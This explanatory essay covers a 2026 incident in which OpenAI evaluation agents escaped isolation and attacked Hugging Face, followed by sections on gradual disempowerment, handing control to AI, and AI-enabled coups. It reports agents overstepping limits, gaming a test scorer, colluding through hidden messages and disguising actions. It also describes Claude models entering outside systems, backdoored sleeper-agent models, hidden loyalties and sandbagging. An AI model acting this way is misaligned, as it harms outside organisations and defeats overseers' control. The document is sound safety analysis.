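In July 2026, reward hacking spread outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable internal prototype. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to turn a known security flaw into a working attack on a practice target. Agents were told to use only one particular flaw and warned that any other route would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It ran them in a closed environment with no direct access to the internet.

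Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. Starting on 8 July, they reached the internet, and they also found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated.

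The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that they were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents could already produce the required answers, but in their reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

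These models write out their reasoning as they work, and Wijk and colleagues read it in about 1,300 records of agents' activity, with extensive help from AI. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the cheating research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, though at least one refused after judging the work malicious. In about 7% of the records, agents deliberately disguised some of their actions. The disguises the investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people.

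OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got out. By then Hugging Face had shut them out (on 13 July) and published its *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) without knowing whose AI was responsible. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack at that point.

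OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they took that system offline. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

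The agents ran their own code on parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public. The agents also used accounts on four other online services and broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was unharmed. The attack did little damage for its size, partly because the agents had no need to destroy anything.

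OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype and tightened its network controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Its longer-term plan covers containment, automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training, and faster responses to incidents. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test. That finding is reassuring for customers, but less so for laboratories, where companies run their newest models before these protections are in place.

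### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic also searched its own records and found four similar cases, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Claude therefore had some reason to treat the targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

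That excuse does not cover a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That figure does not estimate the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, because the test demanded hacking and ran without the usual safeguards. The four cases in 481 million records do not show that such behaviour is rare either, since most of those records came from settings where an agent had no opportunity to attack anyone.

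Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on poor security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Did the agents go rogue?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Cameron (2026) wrote in Scientific American that the agent "ran amok", under the headline *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it" by cheating. He added that letting it get so far was probably slightly reckless. On this reading, the fault lies with the people who told the agent to hack, removed its safeguards and failed to watch it.

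Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) went further and called the incident exactly what people worried about AI had predicted. They consider an agent that pursues its task past every limit to be out of control. Both views are compatible with a Hugging Face engineer's comment to Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

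Woodward spoke five weeks before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, which weaken his first point. OpenAI asked the agents to use one flaw against a practice target, and they knowingly did something else. His second point, that people were careless, is now stronger. The episode meets the UN panel's definition of loss of control but not the stricter one used by Bengio and colleagues, because people regained control without much difficulty.

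The most important disagreement for the future is about what caused the behaviour. If the test caused it, the same models should behave well when given achievable tasks and clear instructions. If training gave them a general drive to score well, they should also cheat at unrelated work, ignore clear prohibitions, and stop mainly when they expect a penalty.

The evidence is mixed. The concentration of trouble among the unsolved tasks and the large improvement under OpenAI's product instructions both suggest that the test caused it. But the agents in July already had a clear instruction about which flaw to use. OpenAI also found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during the training runs behind the incident. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only others could use, which is hard to explain as doing what they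 were asked. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together. If so, developers taught a useful habit that also took a form they did not want.

The improvement under product instructions has two possible explanations. The models may follow clear instructions, or they may take them as a sign of what the grader will penalise. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help tell these apart. Researchers would teach one copy of the prototype that graders reward staying within limits and another that graders reward success by any means, while telling both that their users want the limits respected. If only the first copy respected the limits, the models' expectations about grading would be the better explanation.

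The Decoder reported that METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and test what happens when developers remove parts of that data. Wijk and colleagues could do none of this with the prototype, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

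The agents collected credentials, administrator rights and allies in order to pass a test. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it did not require a grand or lasting aim. Nothing in the record shows that any agent wanted power for its own sake. One of the leading agents had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would help it cheat, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when they did not.

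### Low risk, for now

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing serious harm without being caught. Its other claims concern the models' aims and the company's monitoring.

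METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

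The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, unless evidence about their aims or the developer's safeguards improves as quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

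## How people could give up control without any takeover

People could lose control even to AI systems that follow their instructions and hide nothing. In gradual disempowerment, institutions stop needing people and then stop serving them. In a handover, people decide that AI should govern because it would do the job better.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government that drives out its taxpayers, for example, goes bankrupt. If AI can do the work, institutions lose that second reason to look after people, and people's deliberate choices lose force too, as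 when workers strike against an employer who doesn't need them.

People's influence over the economy depends on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Businesses sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because it could also do the new tasks. A company that kept people checking every decision would be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human staff, while AI brings few such costs. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

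In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people still do some of the work, then collapse before automation is complete. High wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against their argument. But the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero. If some valuable work always needed people, wages could stay high, because that work would limit total output.

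If the loss were only relative, people might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while AI systems made most of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the worse case, an absolute loss, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities, even though entertainment cost almost nothing.

### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to living things that spread from person to person. Some help the people who adopt them, and others exploit them. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might survive without a healthy human community to carry it.

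An early example of a personality spreading between AI models is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and later models were trained on them. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and much of the spread happened because Sydney fascinated people, so this is only a faint hint of a culture that can continue without them.

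The argument about the state is stronger. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers, police and clerks, and taxpayers willing to pay for them. Machines may soon do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, and governments could tax the output of data centres instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues add that human police can refuse an order and that a population can revolt as a last resort. AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

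These changes would also help a small group seize power, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. A well-meaning government might automate its tax office to save money, its courts to clear a backlog and its police to reduce crime. All three reforms might work, but politicians would then need AI to draft new laws and explain existing ones, and citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge decisions. Ball warns that people can be losing power even while they still vote.

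### How one loss leads to another

If the economy stopped serving people, voters could tax AI companies, and a culture that valued human work could persuade businesses to keep hiring. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy also shapes politics and culture. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Favourable laws and opinions then bring them more profit, which they can spend on more influence. A state that needs fewer skilled workers also has less reason to educate its people, and poorly educated people are less able to defend their interests.

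Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but people would come to depend on a government that needed them less and less. If officials regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, they would gain power over what people read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would avoid that problem, but if AI had already manipulated the voters, their decisions would do more damage.

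### A state that lives on AI taxes

The figures below describe an invented country whose government collects $100 billion a year before and after AI takes over most work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from households' wages and spending | $70 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue from AI companies | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| Other revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost if a protest cuts household revenue by a fifth | $14 billion | $2 billion |
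| Cost if AI companies move a fifth of their business abroad | $2 billion | $14 billion |

Suppose a government wants to postpone an election. Before automation, strikes and unpaid taxes could cost it 14% of its budget, so it would have a strong reason to give way. After automation, the same protest would cost 2%, and the government could recover the money by cutting the payments the protesters now lived on. Everyone would still have the right to vote, but AI companies would have gained the leverage that households had lost. If the companies threatened to leave unless they got cheap electricity at the expense of higher household bills, their departure would cost the government seven times as much as before.

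Oil states are the closest real-world comparison. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on outside income, such as oil sales, rather than on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The evidence that oil causes dictatorship is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one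 that taxes its citizens heavily. That is encouraging for democracies that may come to live on AI revenue.

The comparison with oil may still understate the danger. A king with oil needs people to staff his army and ministries, whereas a government with capable AI might need very few. Unlike an oil field, an AI company could also lobby the government or move abroad.

### Owners, voters and advisers

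Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could own the AI companies and still lose power, which challenges the view that humans would be in charge as long as the AI did what its owners wanted. They use an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points to England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders could likewise keep their shares while AI made decisions too fast and too complicated for them to follow. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence for relative loss than for absolute loss. And if the owners did keep control, a small number of people would rule.

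Voters might also protect themselves even if they were no longer economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they have full rights and receive a great deal of public money. But the state still needs workers, and workers expect to become pensioners, which weakens this precedent. Competition between countries adds another problem, because a country that limited AI to protect its people might fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps that would need international agreement to succeed.

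A more hopeful idea, which Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposals, is to give everyone a capable and loyal AI adviser, or "AI delegate". A delegate could read a thousand-page law, explain how it would affect its owner and help people with the same interests find one another. Delegates would also have to help people make binding agreements, because advice that is good for each person could still leave everyone worse off. For example, an honest delegate might tell each shopkeeper to replace her staff with AI because her rivals were about to replace theirs, and all the shopkeepers might end up with fewer customers who could afford to buy anything.

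Some critics doubt that institutions can do entirely without people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even human-level AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, officials will keep some of their power to refuse. Ball argues that someone who believed AI would displace people, and who heard five or ten years ago what it can do today, would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. This counts against confident forecasts of rapid displacement, but it is weaker evidence about the final result, since the model of wages also begins with good years.

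Kulveit and colleagues also claim that disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, which is a much larger step than losing influence. If the economy grew tenfold, feeding everyone would take about a tenth of the share of output it takes now, so even a little goodwill from owners, governments or AI systems might be enough. They would answer that people with no power cannot count on goodwill when something more competitive has a use for the land.

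### Drift without malice

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a similar danger at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. In his scenario, AI becomes so useful and so much smarter than people that they rely on it without understanding it. Society then veers in a strange direction, although the AI never rebels and nobody means any harm. Altman imagined a US president who could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations but could not really understand its reasoning. He also worried about young people who already felt unable to make a decision without consulting ChatGPT.

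Even a conscientious leader might stop checking an AI's recommendations if her checks caused more errors than they prevented. Suppose a minister receives 1,000 recommendations a week from an AI that is right 99% of the time. She notices eight of its ten mistakes but also objects to 5% of the 990 good recommendations, so only eight of her roughly 58 objections are correct. If all errors are about equally harmful, she will do better by approving everything, and after a few years of this she may no longer know enough to object. Her checks would still be worthwhile if the AI's rare mistakes were disastrous and needless delays did little harm.

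The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears the result of people giving up control more than he fears killer robots or an engineered virus. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his warning that within five to 20 years people everywhere "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Trees and cats would still exist, but nobody would understand finance, politics or science.

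Most people already understand little about banking or the power grid. They depend on specialists, whom a court or a parliament can question and other specialists can contradict. Harari describes a world without such specialists, in which voters could see that their savings had disappeared but no human could tell them why. AI could explain some of it, perhaps better than any specialist, but people would have no independent way to check the explanation.

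### The dispute of November 2026

Altman's president hands over power by habit, but in November 2026 AI companies argued about whether people should ever do so on purpose. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

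This is reasonable evidence that some people at Anthropic hold the view, but it does not show how many do or what they would hand over. The slide was several years old, and a phrase on it does not establish company policy. Anthropic told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

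Rival executives had already publicly opposed a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times event that month. Elon Musk, by contrast, repeated his old prediction that people would be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence.

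In an October lecture at Harvard, which he published as an essay the following month, Ball had named the view he opposes the "silent consensus". It is the AI industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force directing society. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives his own views, not OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share the consensus because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He despises it and wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities. But he conceded that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

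Amodei responded to Axios's report the day it came out, but Axios stood by its story. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposed letting AI govern society, but had mixed views on letting it finish particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

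Amodei and Altman therefore disagreed less than the headlines implied. Both reject rule by AI, and both sell systems that take over more and more human decisions. They have not agreed on where people should stop handing decisions over.

### Competence and legitimacy

The argument for letting AI make decisions because it is more competent is simplest for self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 8,000. Then 32,000 more people die each year that humans keep driving. Supporters of handing over control apply the same reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention. They argue that once AI demonstrably does such work better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational and perhaps unethical.

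Driving suits this argument unusually well because almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, cars cover enough miles to show which driver is safer, and a city can take the AI off the road if something goes wrong. In government, people disagree about whether higher pensions are worth higher taxes, so no score can settle who decides better. A good record on ordinary budgets would also be little evidence of what an AI would do in its first war. A good record is weaker evidence still if the system can detect when people are testing it, as some current models can.

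The argument from legitimacy holds that the right to rule comes from the consent of the people who must live with the decisions, so it would apply even to an AI with a perfect record. A surgeon may know better than her patient what the patient needs, but she still has to ask before operating. Amodei agrees, writing that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and he compares the question to old arguments about autocracy.

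Consent can also justify delegation. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates because specialists do it better, and hardly anyone considers this tyranny. If voters chose to let an AI set the rates, the argument from legitimacy would not count against it, as long as they could change their minds. The argument does rule out a permanent handover, because today's voters cannot consent on behalf of people who will want a different government in 50 years.

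If people keep control, some may die because of decisions an AI would have made better. Mills notes that Amodei has accepted this in principle, saying there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. People could avoid most of this harm by taking an AI's advice and keeping the final decision. This works less well when a decision must be made in seconds, as in missile defence, or when the person in charge approves everything the AI recommends, like the minister with her 1,000 recommendations.

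### When a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction between governing society and finishing a task is clear for small tasks but becomes less clear as they grow. An AI that reads a scan is doing a task, and so is one that runs a hospital. If a government tells an AI to run the national health budget and save as many years of life as possible, that is still a task. But to carry it out, the AI must make decisions that people elect governments to make, such as favouring children over the old and closing some towns' hospitals while keeping others open.

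The size of a task therefore matters less than whether people choose whose interests come first and can still reverse the result. A cancer drug designed by AI passes this test because a regulator can refuse it. Some of Amodei's earlier ideas pass less clearly. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", although he added that their judgement could derive from human values. AI systems that distributed resources this way would be governing, even if their values came from people. He has also said that AI may come to lead scientific research and give orders to the humans in the laboratory. People would keep control only if someone outside the project could stop it.

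Building the next generation of AI could affect every other technical task, since it helps determine what later systems can do and what they pursue. Amodei accepts limits on this work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is long enough to run tests, but probably too short to understand a system far more capable than its testers.

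The distinction also applies to each system separately, while gradual disempowerment comes from their combined effect. A bank lets AI approve loans, an employer lets it choose whom to hire, and a welfare office lets it decide who qualifies for help. None of them has asked AI to govern, but a person rejected by all three systems may have no human to appeal to. If most institutions work this way, AI decides much of what a government would otherwise decide.

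In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a joint statement on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, whatever tasks it does. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The first limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

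*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement leaves out where that first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it and what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position, so its position involves more than slogans. But a limit on intelligence would do little against gradual disempowerment, which does not require superintelligence. An AI no smarter than the average clerk could replace most clerks if it cost a tenth as much.

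## How a few people could use AI to seize power

A coup, unlike gradual disempowerment, needs somebody who wants power. So far it has also needed many people willing to help, whom Anthropic calls the "many hands" in its instructions for how Claude should behave.

### Why plotters have needed helpers

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent hundreds of soldiers to the National Assembly, election offices and other sites. Special forces smashed the assembly's windows and scuffled with protesters. WBHM's *South Korea’s president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law* reports that some senior officers later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out before they could vote down his decree. Yoon said the troops were there to keep order. Enough lawmakers got in to vote, including some from his own party, and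 they unanimously rejected the decree. Martial law lasted six hours, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

The soldiers had the weapons to clear the building, but many held back. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to lift martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who put little effort into carrying out their orders. Machines that obeyed Yoon would probably have removed the lawmakers from the chamber.

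Soldiers can't be relied on to refuse to take part in a coup, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Those who do refuse aren't always acting on conscience. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make their victory look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the generals, tell them that everyone has agreed and wait to see whether anybody objects. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of an army can win this way if the other soldiers don't know how many of them oppose the coup.

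Helpers also make a plot hard to hide. Suppose each one has a 0.5% chance of warning somebody, independently of the others. A plot with ten helpers then has a 95% chance of staying secret, while one with 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. Replacing 990 of those 1,000 helpers with software that would not reveal the plot would raise its chance of staying secret to 95%.

### AI that takes one person's orders

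*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three things that would make such a plan easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, strategy, weapons design and other skills useful for seizing power. No such AI existed when the report came out.

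A head of state is in the best position to get an openly loyal AI workforce. He would need AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and the authority to decide whose orders it follows. He might get that authority without breaking any law. A US president is commander-in-chief, and nobody has expected drones to check whether their orders are legal. Davidson thinks an army of robots that obeys only the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids one. Such an army could even come about by accident. In one of Forethought's examples, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict.

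There would be plenty of warning. Journalists would write about the contracts, officials would resign and somebody would go to court. But the leader could give a respectable reason for each step, and during a war scare the objections might sound theoretical.

Forethought's main remedy is to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, or using a large group could require approval from several people. Forethought more tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens and should have an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

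It also recommends that AI refuse illegal orders, which is hard because somebody has to interpret the law. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it obeys a court or a committee, that body could stage the coup. If it follows only the text, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, also pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law. An army of law-abiding machines would have sided with the king. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much, and that a country that automates its army will have decided in advance whom the army supports in a constitutional crisis.

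### Loyalties that nobody can see

A company executive could not openly order the army's robots to obey him, but he might arrange for them to be secretly loyal to him. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while it advances someone else's interests. A government official, a senior engineer or a foreign power could also try to create such a system, but Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

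The plotter would have to change how the AI learns without his colleagues noticing, get it through every test, and then get it into important institutions. This now takes a lot of skilled work and leaves records. It would become much easier if AI did the research, because an executive could give the order without telling any other person. AI systems with a hidden loyalty could then build the same loyalty into their successors.

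Researchers have already trained hidden behaviour into AI models in the laboratory. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that auditors who can only question the model from outside do not detect them. The paper also mentions a frontier model in public use that consulted one person's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. This is far less serious than plotting on that person's behalf, and it may not have been deliberate, but it shows how an AI product can favour one person without telling its users.

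A well-hidden loyalty in an AI model might go undetected until the model acted on it. The plotter would still be taking a risk, because anyone who kept a copy of the model could examine it years later with better methods. Davidson thinks this uncertainty might deter companies from trying this until quite late in AI development. A president who publicly demands loyal machines doesn't face the same risk, because there is no secret to discover.

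Auditors do much better if they can examine more than a model's answers. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see the internals, the training data and the code. Its other suggestions are ordinary security practice: different teams should control different stages of development, several people should review each change, and the company should store a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone can check whether somebody has altered it.

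The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US executive branch has good reason to look for AI that favours a company or a foreign state, but no reason to look for AI that favours the executive branch. The bodies able to test the strongest models for the government all belong to that branch, and their results are classified. Government workers are also coming to depend on these systems. According to IAPS's *AI Integrity*, over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily.

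Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and not to help plant hidden loyalties in AI systems. This would be a real obstacle to an executive who had to use Claude to plant them, but a smaller one if the executive could first train a version without the rule.

### Keeping the strongest AI to oneself

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Company heads and senior officials are the obvious candidates. They would need a large lead over rival developers, a reason to withhold the AI from the public, and a way to use it without their own staff watching. They could easily justify withholding an AI that can design weapons. To avoid being monitored, a chief executive could tell his staff that monitoring slows him down, and a president could cite national security.

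Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI worker, if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as an employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The assumption about computation may be badly wrong, but far fewer copies would still matter. A politician with a million AI strategists, lawyers and speechwriters would have a great advantage over an opponent with a staff of 50.

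Outsiders might notice unusual use of computing power, or staff losing access to the best models. But they might notice nothing, because a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its owner's strength.

The remedy is to share access to AI capabilities. Forethought wants developers to release skills such as political strategy widely, and to show the more dangerous ones to auditors, employees and legislators from all the main parties. It also wants them to give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems. Anthropic did something like this in spring 2026. It judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. That was probably responsible, but it left one private company to decide who could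 defend themselves first.

Sharing AI adds risk, because each additional user might misuse it or let it be stolen. A single national project would be easier to guard and would not have to race against domestic rivals, but it would also have no competitor able to check its work. Forethought therefore advises against one unless other dangers make it necessary. Davidson adds that a national project carefully designed to prevent a coup could be safer than the present arrangement, in which very little restrains the companies or the president.

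### From Project Prometheus to the White House

One of Forethought's invented scenarios combines all three dangers. In 2030 the US government puts the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) under a single body, Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. The table shows his rise to power.

| Step in the scenario | Possible with AI of late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The government centralises frontier AI and gives Reeves broad authority | Yes. This takes a political decision and no new technology |
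| Reeves replaces human researchers with AI that answers only to him | Partly. AI writes much of the code at leading companies, but people still direct the research |
| His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him | Yes, though a model that follows rules like Claude's should refuse |
| His AI workforce plants the loyalty, and each generation passes it on | No. Researchers have planted simple loyalties, but nobody has shown that they survive many generations of frontier models |
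| No outside organisation can find it | Uncertain. Outside tests are weak, but no developer is far ahead of all the others |
| The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communications loyal to Reeves | No. They use AI widely, but human beings still make up the army |
| Robots surround the White House, the generals cannot stop them, and Reeves declares himself head of state | No. No army has robots that could hold a capital without human help |

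Military use of AI has gone further than the last two rows may suggest. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support real targeting. A hidden loyalty in such a system could distort advice or leak plans today, although it could not capture a city. Forethought describes a scenario in which plotters seize power by hacking the AI adviser that most officers rely on and having it tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account. This plan requires no robots, but it depends on officers trusting the same adviser and not calling each other to check.

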